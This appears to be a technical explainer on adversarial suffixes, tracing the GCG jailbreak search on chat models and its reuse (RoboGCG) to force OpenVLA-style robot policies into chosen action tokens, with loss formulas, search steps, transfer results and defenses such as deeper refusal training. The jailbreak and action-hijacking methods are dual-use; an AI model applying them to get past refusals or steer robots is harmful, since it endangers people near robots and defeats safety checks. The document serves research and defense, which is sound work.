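# Adversarial text suffixes that control robot action tokens

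## How a robot policy turns an instruction into action tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In some of the best-known VLAs the movements leave the network by the same route as words: at each position the network picks an entry from a fixed vocabulary, and some entries stand for movements instead of pieces of text. An entry that stands for a movement value, or for part of a movement, is an action token. (Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term more widely, for any intermediate output that leads to a movement,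 written plans and program code included. The attacks concern the narrow kind.)

When a robot's movements are entries in a model's vocabulary, text can control its motors unusually directly. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer search could find strings, called adversarial suffixes, that pushed chat models towards outputs of the attacker's choosing when added to a request. The same search can target a particular robot movement, or no movement, and the arm carries out whatever the model outputs. How well the attack works and how long its effect lasts depend on what the tokens stand for and how often the model computes them.

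### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a rare or misspelled one usually splits into several. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, and the network transforms the sequence of vectors into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model emits a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next position.

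A VLA that works this way produces a movement as a short string of tokens. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, write the probability of the whole string as a product, which for seven tokens reads:

p(a₁ … a₇ | image, instruction) = p(a₁ | image, instruction) × p(a₂ | image, instruction, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | image, instruction, a₁ … a₆)

Every factor depends on the instruction, so altering the text can change all seven. Each factor also depends on the tokens before it, so a changed first token affects the later ones. Most of these models decode greedily, taking the most probable token at each position, so an attacker only needs to make the target token slightly more probable than any other for the arm to act on it.

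For each training example, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly, and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation with the weights fixed to find how the loss depends on the embeddings of the input text. The attacker substitutes the tokens of the desired movement (the target action) for the correct answer and searches for text that lowers the loss.

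Tokens are discrete, though, so an attacker can't move "cup" slightly towards another word. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might work. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method from the chat-model work, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tests them and keeps the best. GCG requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error.

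### One control step in OpenVLA

The usual target is OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available weights. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that researchers had evaluated most earlier attacks on this model alone, and in simulation. OpenVLA's developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the first camera image to success or time-out.

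A control step starts with a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders turn patches of the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps these into the input space of the language model, Llama 2. The instruction goes through Llama's ordinary tokenizer. The image vectors and text tokens form one sequence, which the language model continues with seven tokens: three for the change in position (x, y, z), three for the change in rotation (roll, pitch, yaw) and one for the gripper. Software converts these tokens back into seven numbers, and the arm makes the small movement they specify. The camera then takes a new picture, and the computation runs again with that picture and the same instruction.

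Only the instruction carries over from one step to the next. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenVLA's history length as one, meaning that the policy (the robotics term for whatever maps observations to actions) receives only the current image and the instruction. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of input from the arm's joint sensors. It also reports a speed of about six steps per second on one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, the network processes the same instruction about 180 times in half a minute.

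Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the instruction as "a persistent parameter of the closed-loop controller" in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. The loop is closed because each action changes the next image, and the next image changes the next action. A suffix in the instruction can influence the action at every step without further effort from the attacker. But it also has to work on images that did not exist when the attacker searched for the suffix, because the arm's movements produce them. Persistence is how long one fixed suffix keeps producing the target action as the camera image changes.

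A target action that holds the arm still should be easier to sustain than one that moves it. If neither the arm nor anything else in the scene moves, the next image is nearly the same as the last, and a greedy policy without memory will tend to output the same action. The policy can't detect that it is stuck because it has no record of previous steps. A target action that moves the arm lacks this advantage because each success changes the image.

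### Which movement each token stands for

The rule that converts continuous movements into tokens and back is the action tokenizer. OpenVLA's is simple. For each dimension separately, its makers took the interval between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the values in the training data and divided it into 256 bins of equal width. RT-2, the earlier Google DeepMind model whose recipe they followed, had used the minimum and maximum instead. The trouble with those is that a few freak recordings can stretch the interval and make every bin coarser. (Anyone who reads around will find 512 bins attributed to OpenVLA in Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*; OpenVLA's own paper has 256, and so do Choi and colleagues.)

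As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the 1st percentile for sideways movement is −0.02 m and the 99th is 0.03 m. The interval is 0.05 m long, so each of the 256 bins is about 0.0002 m (0.2 mm) wide. Zero lies 0.02 m above the bottom of the interval, and 0.02 / 0.05 × 256 = 102.4, so zero motion falls in bin 102 if the bins are numbered from 0 to 255. The middle of the range, where bins 127 and 128 meet, represents a movement of 5 mm. At six steps per second, an attacker who used a middle bin to freeze the arm would instead make it move sideways at about 3 cm per second.

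There is no "stop" token. Standing still takes six tokens, one for each position and rotation dimension, and zero may fall in a different bin for each because their ranges differ. OpenVLA's developers removed all-zero actions from one of its training datasets, but the bins that contain zero remain because ordinary movements use them one dimension at a time. The encoding also limits how far the robot can move in a single step. In the example, no token stands for more than 3 cm, whatever the instruction contains. A dangerous movement therefore has to build up over many steps, which is one reason persistence matters so much.

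The loss treats bins as unrelated categories. If the target is bin 102, bin 103 counts as a miss just as bin 255 does, even though it would move the arm only a fifth of a millimetre further than the target. An attack can keep the arm nearly motionless without matching the exact target tokens. It can also match six of the seven tokens and fail badly if the seventh opens the gripper.

Each of the 256 bins needs a token in the vocabulary, but Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 for additions, so OpenVLA overwrites the last 256 tokens, which are the least used, with action tokens. The model is trained to predict them with the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the action tokens. Action tokens therefore share an output layer and softmax with text tokens. When Choi and colleagues tested random sampling from OpenVLA's output, they first masked the non-action tokens so that the model could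 not produce text in place of a movement.

This shared vocabulary explains why an attacker can use a search built for chat models on a robot with hardly any change. In both cases, the attacker is looking for text that raises the probability of certain vocabulary entries. It does not show that sharing a vocabulary makes a model easier to manipulate. Showing that would require a comparison with models that produce movements in some other way.

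### Other ways to output a movement

By September 2026, *ICI-VLA* (2026) had sorted current VLAs into models with continuous action heads, models with discrete tokens, and custom designs, with action-as-text models as a newer alternative. The VLAs that matter most for the attack experiments differ as follows.

| Model | What comes out | Vocabulary entries for movement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 tokens per step | 256, written over rare text entries |
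| SpatialVLA | 3 tokens per step | 8,194 |
| π0-FAST | a varying number of tokens per chunk of steps | 2,048 |
| VLA-0 | whole numbers written as text | none of its own |
| π0, SmolVLA | continuous values from a separate network | none |

*SpatialVLA* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) still uses bins, but packs several dimensions into one token. The first token stands for a cell in a three-dimensional grid of directions and distances, the second stands for a cell in a grid of rotations, and the third opens or closes the gripper. Qu and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the movements in the training data and cut it into slices of equal probability, so common movements get finer cells. The action tokens have new embeddings that start from random values, while the embeddings of the text tokens stay frozen during pre-training.

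*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) replaces binning, which uses one token per dimension per time step, with a tokenizer that compresses a whole chunk of future actions. At high control rates, neighbouring binned tokens are almost identical, so a model can get a low training loss by copying the last one. *FAST* shows this on a toy task in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. As the sampling rate rose from 25 to 800 points per curve, the error of the binned version climbed steeply, until the network just repeated its first value. The new tokenizer describes each action dimension as a sum of slow and fast waves (a discrete cosine transform, as in JPEG images). It then rounds the coefficients and compresses the resulting list with byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent combinations into single tokens.

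With FAST, a token stands for a run of wave coefficients, possibly from several dimensions. Swapping it for a token that covers a longer run shifts the position of every coefficient after it. An attacker can still write down a target sequence, but a single token no longer corresponds to a single movement such as "2 mm to the left". Li and colleagues attribute the differences in robustness among three models to the models' tokenizers.

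*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses no special tokens. It instructs an unmodified vision-language model to write movements as whole numbers separated by spaces, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Goyal and colleagues object to OpenVLA's scheme because fine control can require thousands of bins, which do not fit well into a text vocabulary, and because overwriting vocabulary entries damages what the model has learned about language. VLA-0's movement tokens are ordinary digits, so text and actions use the same tokens. At each step the model predicts several future actions, and in simulation the robot executes the average of the current and earlier predictions for that moment. This may matter for attacks, because averaging would dilute a single bad output.

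Policies with continuous action heads produce movements without action tokens. In π0 and SmolVLA, the language model supplies internal features to a second network, which turns random noise into a movement. Zhao and colleagues describe the common version of this method, flow matching. During training, the network learns the direction from a noise sample to a demonstrated movement. When the robot runs, the software follows that direction in a few small steps. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing such models as generating chunks of actions directly. An attacker therefore can't search for text that raises the probability of chosen action tokens. However, the instruction still influences the movement through the features, so an attacker can score candidate strings by the movement they produce.

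Some models combine these families. In one trained by Zhao and colleagues, a flow-matching head proposes movements, each movement is rewritten as FAST codes spelled out in digits, and the language model ranks them. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several other tokenizers in which a network learns the codes from data. OpenVLA uses the oldest and simplest scheme in the field, so results on it may not apply to the others.

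### What the attacker controls

The text attacks all assume that the attacker can write or alter the instruction only once, before the episode starts, and cannot change the weights, the camera, the objects on the table or the robot. Puthumanaillam and colleagues state this assumption most exactly. It excludes two other large families of attack, both of which Li and colleagues also test: doctored images or printed patches in the camera's view, and backdoors planted in the training data.

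Before carrying out the attack, the attacker can test as many candidate strings on a copy of the model as the budget allows. A gradient search also requires the model's weights. Anyone can download OpenVLA's weights, but assuming this kind of access is a much stronger assumption for a closed commercial robot. Puthumanaillam and colleagues concede that even the query access they assume may overestimate what an attacker can do against a locked-down system.

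In many settings, an attacker who can write the robot's instruction could simply write a harmful one, and that plain instruction is then the baseline an adversarial string must outperform. The string is useful in narrower cases, such as when a person or a filter checks the instruction before the robot gets it. For this reason, Puthumanaillam and colleagues admit only prompts that stay close to the original wording and do not name the attacker's goal. A string is also useful when the target is a raw motor command, such as "lower the gripper by the largest step, whatever is in view", which has no counterpart among ordinary household tasks.

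### LIBERO and three ways of counting success

Most of the experiments run in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four task suites. Spatial varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the objects to handle, Goal varies the task, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) has tasks with several stages. Each suite has ten tasks, and researchers commonly run 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 episodes across all four suites.

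Even without interference, OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO is 76.5% according to Goyal and colleagues, and 75.7% in Choi and colleagues' own runs. On the Long suite it completes only a little over half the episodes. Several later models reach the mid-nineties, but these scores overstate their ability. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle and the arm's starting position in *LIBERO-Plus*, success fell from 95% to below 30%. They also found that models were largely insensitive to variations in wording and tended to ignore the instruction completely. A good LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a model was using the instruction at all. A few extra characters could still take over the arm, because a model that is indifferent to ordinary rephrasing may still respond to strings that a search has picked for their effect.

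Papers measure an attack's success in three ways. Li and colleagues define the static rate as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. The task failure rate is the share in which the robot does not complete its assigned task, for any reason; *When Alignment Fails* (2025) computes it as one minus the success rate. The redirection rate, from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, is the share of eligible episodes in which the search finds an allowed prompt that leads to the attacker's chosen outcome instead of the assigned one.

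Redirection rates, static rates and task failure rates cannot be compared directly. A string with no effect on OpenVLA would have a redirection rate of zero and a static rate presumably close to zero, but a task failure rate of about 24%, or about 47% on the Long suite, because the model fails that often without an attack. Li and colleagues warn that when a trial fails, one often cannot tell whether the attack or the model's own limits caused it. An arm that never moves fails nearly every task, so a static rate of 80% is a much stronger result than a task failure rate of 80%.

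The redirection rate also has a different denominator. It counts only eligible episodes, in which the robot completes the assigned task under the normal instruction and also completes the attacker's task when told to do so in plain words. For OpenVLA, the first condition held in 76.5% of episodes and the second in 69.4%. If both figures cover the same episodes, between 46% and 69% of them were eligible. The search runs separately on each episode, with the starting positions fixed. A redirection rate of 90% therefore means that the search found a working prompt for each of nine in ten eligible episodes, not that a single prompt worked in all of them.

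## Optimised suffixes against chat models, 2023

The suffix attacks on robots borrow their method from a paper on chatbots, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023). Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Users had already found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around these refusals, but finding them took ingenuity, and attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. Zou and colleagues left the harmful request unchanged and had a computer choose a string of tokens to add after it.

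### Why the target is only an opening phrase

The search needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues used the negative log-probability of a target text with tokens t₁ to t_H:

L(suffix) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | request, suffix) = −log p(t₁ | request, suffix) − … − log p(t_H | request, suffix, t₁ … t_{H−1})

For a robot, the t's are the tokens of the target action. The loss is a sum over these tokens, so one improbable token can dominate it. Suppose the target has eight tokens and the first is "Sure". The model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.001, because its training favours "I cannot", and gives each of the other seven 0.9. The loss is then about 7.6, of which 6.9 comes from "Sure", so the search mostly works on making that token more likely.

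Zou and colleagues targeted only the start of the model's reply, a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and left the rest open. They assumed that a model that had begun to comply would probably continue. They did not target a complete harmful answer because a harmful question has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely for that particular model. A full answer also fits only one question, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

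The restatement matters because, with only "Sure" as the target, the search could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. That suffix would make "Sure" very likely, but the reply would be harmless.

### Choosing among 640,000 swaps

Once the loss is fixed, the attacker must find tokens that lower it. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps. The surest way to pick the best swap is to run the model on all 640,000 altered strings, but repeating this for hundreds of swaps would take too much computation to be practical.

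Gradients can be used to make a shortlist. A program can represent the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the current token. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list has one entry per vocabulary token, which estimates how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. A single backward pass through the network gives all 640,000 estimates.

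Because the estimates are rough, GCG uses them only to choose which swaps to test. It pools the most promising replacement tokens for every position and draws a random sample of swaps from that pool. It then runs the model on each sampled string to get the true loss, keeps the string with the lowest loss, and computes new gradients from there. As written, the algorithm keeps this string even when its loss is higher than that of the string it replaces. In the 2023 experiments, each round tested fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps.

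Very little of this was new, as *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) had used nearly the same search to find out what language models already know. It looked for trigger words that, when placed next to a film review, would make a model without fine-tuning fill in a blank with a word that matched the review's sentiment. With the right triggers, RoBERTa classified reviews with 91% accuracy. Like GCG, AutoPrompt ranks replacements by gradient and tests the best ones exactly. But AutoPrompt first picks one position and considers swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions in the same round. If the position AutoPrompt picks has no good swap, the round is presumably wasted.

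Later work casts some doubt on how much the gradient contributes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG against AI agents, models that read things like emails and operate software tools, by hiding the optimised text in material the agent would read. On a small open model, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time with gradient ranking and about 33% when they replaced the ranking with random proposals and changed nothing else. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call discrete searches of this kind "extremely inefficient and close to random search". If that holds generally, GCG works mainly because it tests candidates exactly, and an attacker without gradients is at less of a disadvantage than the method's name implies. Such an attacker would still need the model's output probabilities to score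 each candidate, and many commercial services do not reveal these in full. The agent experiment covered one 4-billion-parameter model on two groups of tasks, so it doesn't settle what gradients add elsewhere.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix tuned to a single request may fail on others. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each of 25 harmful requests its own affirmative target and minimised the sum of the 25 losses. They also summed the gradients, after limiting the size of each so that no single request could dominate. They got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix succeeded on all the current ones than by starting with all 25. The losses could also be summed over camera images, which is roughly what a suffix would need to keep working on a robot as its view changes.

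The same method can be used on several models at once by adding up their losses and searching for a suffix that lowers the total. The models must share a tokenizer for their gradients to be added, since otherwise entry 5,000 in one gradient refers to a different piece of text than entry 5,000 in another. Zou and colleagues used two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, both openly available chat models. They hoped that a suffix that works on several models exploits something they have in common, and so might also work on a closed model whose weights the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer. More searching did not always improve transfer. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined while the loss on the open models flattened out, which looks like overfitting.

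### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues created a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second has 500 harmful instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" ran a separate search for each of the first 100 harmful strings and the first 100 harmful behaviours in its benchmark, AdvBench. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, GCG produced 88 of the exact strings and 99 of the behaviours. AutoPrompt, an older method given the same number of tests per round, produced 25 of the strings and 95 of the behaviours. AutoPrompt was therefore nearly as good at producing harmful behaviours on Vicuna, and GCG's advantage was mainly in producing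 particular tokens, which someone attacking a robot often needs. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to break. GCG produced 57 strings and 56 behaviours from it, while AutoPrompt produced 3 and 45.

A single suffix optimised over 25 behaviours worked on 98% of 100 new behaviours on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. Surprisingly, the Llama 2 figure is much higher than the 56% achieved by optimising a separate suffix for each behaviour, possibly because summing over many behaviours gives the search a less noisy signal than using one.

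The transfer results made the paper famous. Its introduction reports success of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results, over 388 harmful behaviours, are more mixed:

| Success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
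| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The highest success rates come from trying several suffixes on each request and counting a success if any worked. Because PaLM-2's answers varied from run to run, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The 2.1% success rate is for Claude 2 only, and the attacks worked on its predecessor almost half the time.

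GPT-3.5 was also an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so a suffix optimised on Vicuna was in effect optimised on a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues make this point, and also note that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen the text before it reached the model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models, using a classifier instead of string matching to judge whether answers were harmful. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was inconsistent. Suffixes from the original model combinations caused no increase in harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the Gemma models or one of the Starling models. Developers had trained all three on preferences, which are judgements of which of two answers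 is better. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers, including Vicuna, were far easier to jailbreak.

Meade and colleagues also found preference-trained models hard to break when they ran GCG on them directly, but Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate on Llama 2. Other teams have reported results in between. The results most likely differ because of how long the search runs, which of its results the researchers keep and who judges the answers, so a GCG success rate is hard to interpret without those details.

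### Against newer chat models

The old suffixes rarely work on the chat models that most people used in 2025 and 2026. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reran GCG on six models. A single try succeeded 97% of the time on Vicuna and 98% on GPT-3.5, but only 13% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on the small Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer's attack tries to make an agent carry out someone else's command, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for harmful questions. All the models tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

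A model that resists transferred suffixes may still be vulnerable to GCG run on its own weights. Outsiders can run that test on open models but not on GPT-5 or Claude. For a robot policy with public weights, such as OpenVLA, direct attacks are the relevant comparison. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the search directly on three open models. As judged by GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for one with a billion and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. On requests for harmful code, it succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.3% of the time.

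Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size. That may be part of the reason, but the three models also come from different developers and had different safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons in text before it answers. Tan and colleagues also kept the search fairly short to save computing time.

Much early work counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". In the same experiment, the smallest model failed 93.3% of the time by that rule, about 30 points more than when GPT-4o was the judge. Some of the drop in failure rates since 2023 is therefore due to stricter scoring.

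Reasoning before the answer probably also helps, at least when developers train for it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about whether a request is safe. Aiming GCG at the reasoning instead of the answer did garble the reasoning, but the model could still reply safely. Companies may also have blocked the known suffixes without announcing it. Rando and colleagues complain that silent updates to closed models make such results almost impossible to reproduce. Several teams have also proposed filters that catch improbable text, since the suffixes look like gibberish.

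Chat models can still be attacked, but attackers have largely moved from optimised suffixes to readable text. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a method in which one language model writes persuasive instructions for another succeeded 45% of the time, against 24% for GCG, and took less computing time. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that a range of attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19% on average across the systems it tested.

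### Refusals and long answers

One obstacle specific to chat models is refusal training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. The paper also tested a version of Llama 2 without safety training, which answered 69% of harmful requests. Forcing its replies to begin with "I cannot" reduced the rate to 16%, with no other change. Much of the protection therefore came from the opening words, which GCG's target replaces.

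Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, many of them replies that start to comply and then switch to a refusal. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

The second obstacle is the length of the answer. GCG optimises only an opening phrase of perhaps ten tokens, but the harmful content is in the hundreds of tokens that follow. Qi and colleagues measured how often a harmful opening leads to a harmful answer by writing the opening into the model's reply themselves. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens, and still only 57% of the time when they supplied 40.

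## The same search aimed at OpenVLA's action tokens, 2025

OpenVLA has neither obstacle. Its robot training contained no refusals, and its output for one control step is seven tokens, fewer than the opening phrase that GCG targets in a chat model. In June 2025, Eliot Jones, Alexander Robey and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, which used GCG to find suffixes that make a VLA output chosen action tokens. Three of the eight authors, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, also worked on the 2023 chat-model paper. Li and colleagues call the attack RoboGCG in their benchmark.

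Earlier text attacks on robots mostly relied on what the text meant. In RoboPAIR (2024), a program rewrote a harmful request over several rounds until the language model controlling the robot complied. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a Unitree Go2 that ran on GPT-3.5. The language model in such a system turns a request into a plan, so the attacker has to make it produce a harmful plan. RoboGCG doesn't need a harmful request in the prompt. Jones and colleagues kept the GCG search but replaced the chatbot's text loss with the VLA's action-prediction loss, according to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026).

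Later papers differ in how strongly they describe the results. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the suffixes drove OpenVLA to targeted low-level actions, and that a prompt set once at the start kept producing them over many steps. Li, Yin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attack achieved "full reachability of the action space" of commonly used VLAs, with effects that often lasted over longer horizons. *When Alignment Fails* calls it the first GCG-based text attack on VLAs and adds that prompts optimised on one model also worked on others. The overview in *AttackVLA* lists RoboGCG as tested only in simulation.

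Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the most careful of these descriptions, but they also had a reason to make theirs narrow, because their own paper is about controlling whole tasks.

### A loss over seven tokens

Call the seven target tokens a*₁ to a*₇ and the suffix s. The search minimises

L(s) = −log p(a*₁ | image, instruction + s) − log p(a*₂ | image, instruction + s, a*₁) − … − log p(a*₇ | image, instruction + s, a*₁ … a*₆)

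The loss is the same as in 2023, except that the input includes a camera image and the target is movement tokens instead of "Sure, here is". The image stays fixed while the search changes the suffix, so the program computes gradients for the suffix tokens the same way it would for a chat model.

If the model gives each of the seven target tokens a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.74 and the joint probability of all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A robot that sampled its tokens from these probabilities would make the exact target movement a little less than half the time. With greedy decoding, which Puthumanaillam and colleagues used for OpenVLA, the robot would make it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 always ranks first.

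The model can still output the target action when the target tokens have much lower probabilities. If each of the seven target tokens has a probability of only 0.3 and every other token has less, the joint probability is about 0.0002 and the loss is 8.4, but the arm still makes exactly the target movement. If six target tokens instead have a probability of 0.99, and the seventh has 0.4 while another token has 0.6, the loss falls to just under 1, but the output is wrong. If the seventh token controls the gripper, this error could matter more than an error in any other token.

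So a suffix with a lower loss is not always closer to success. A loss below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) does guarantee success for that image, because the joint probability is then above one half, and so every factor in it must be too. At higher losses, one has to check the model's output.

### Why a shared vocabulary might make control easy

The argument for blaming the shared vocabulary is roughly that the attacker can reuse a chat-model search, needs only seven tokens, can choose any bin, meets no refusal training and doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

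Jones and colleagues showed that the same search works on OpenVLA's action tokens, and Li and colleagues later reran it for their benchmark. Reusing the search saves the attacker work. Attacking a model with a separate movement network would require a different loss, but such a model might be just as easy to control.

OpenVLA's format sets the target at seven action tokens, but it is an inference that these are easier to force than a longer piece of text. GCG's success with exact strings of about 16 tokens on Vicuna suggests that seven would be easy. However, once the first few words of a sentence are in place, the model can often predict the rest, so the search needs little extra work to force the later tokens. The parts of a movement are probably less predictable from one another. For example, the arm moving left doesn't determine how far the wrist should turn, so the search may have to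 force several of the seven tokens separately.

The reachability result indicates that optimised text could outweigh the image in OpenVLA, at least for the targets tested. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, because although it gives every bin a probability above zero, that probability could be tiny for every possible suffix if the image outweighed the text. This was plausible because VLAs often ignore ordinary changes of wording.

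These models lack refusal training because developers usually train them by behaviour cloning, which Li, Yin and colleagues describe as raising the probability of the demonstrated action given the observations and the instruction. Each example pairs an instruction with movements, so training doesn't make "I cannot" a likely response to a robot task, and the suffix doesn't have to overcome a refusal. The claim that this makes the attack easier is an inference from chat models, where Meade and colleagues found preference-trained models much harder to break. A direct test would train a VLA to refuse some instructions and then run the same search on it.

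Li, Yin and colleagues cite a flaw exposed by BadRobot, another 2024 attack, in which a verbal refusal doesn't stop the robot from acting. They say that because language and action tokens share a vocabulary, a model can be almost certain of a refusal while unsafe actions are still probable enough for the robot to carry them out. This can't happen at a single OpenVLA output position, where the probabilities of all tokens come from one softmax and add up to one. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.99, the 256 action tokens have at most 0.01 between them. The mismatch makes more sense for the systems that BadRobot attacked, such as Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program for the robot and can produce a refusal alongside a working program.

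If OpenVLA selected a refusal token at the first position, the arm would have no valid command. The shared vocabulary could therefore help a defender somewhat by giving the model a way to decline. This benefit disappears if the software masks text tokens, as Choi and colleagues did when they sampled from the model. The most probable action token is then selected, however small its probability was before masking.

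Another problem for refusal training is that the target has no harmful meaning. "Lower the gripper by the largest step" corresponds to the same tokens whether a sponge or a hand is underneath. Taheri and colleagues confirm that the attack prompt need not refer to harm. It is fairly safe to infer that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would often miss such a target, because the danger depends on the scene.

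A vocabulary shared between text and actions is not enough for RoboGCG to work. SpatialVLA and π0-FAST also generate movements as tokens from a language model, yet RoboGCG's static rate fell from 79% on OpenVLA to 7% and 0% on these two. Text can also misdirect a robot without a shared vocabulary. Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected several policies that have no action tokens by changing a few characters of the instruction. The shared vocabulary does clearly explain why the first attack of this kind needed so few new techniques.

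### Reaching a command and completing a task

OpenVLA can express 256⁷ one-step commands, about 7 × 10¹⁶, because each command has seven numbers with 256 bins each. No experiment could test them all. At six steps per second, a single graphics card would need about 380 million years to run the model once per command, even without any searching. Any claim of full reachability must therefore be theoretical or extrapolated from a sample.

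A sample can only partly support the claim. If, hypothetically, a search succeeded on all of 300 randomly drawn targets, one could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of commands are out of reach. But 1% of 7 × 10¹⁶ is 700 trillion, so that many commands could still be unreachable, and the sample wouldn't show which ones. The number of possible suffixes doesn't guarantee that every command can be reached either, even though a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are commands.

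Safety tests don't need to distinguish all 256⁷ commands. In the earlier example, neighbouring bins differed by a fifth of a millimetre, which will rarely matter. Reducing each of the six position and rotation values to "backwards", "still" or "forwards", and the gripper to open or closed, leaves 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 commands. A laboratory could test every one of them on a range of scenes, and would learn more about the danger than it would from a claim about all 256⁷.

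Reachability also applies to only one image at a time. For a given image and command, it means that some suffix produces that command. A different command or image may need a different suffix. An attacker who could replace the suffix at every step could in effect steer the arm throughout the episode. The usual threat model gives the attacker much weaker control, because it allows only one suffix per episode, chosen before the arm moves.

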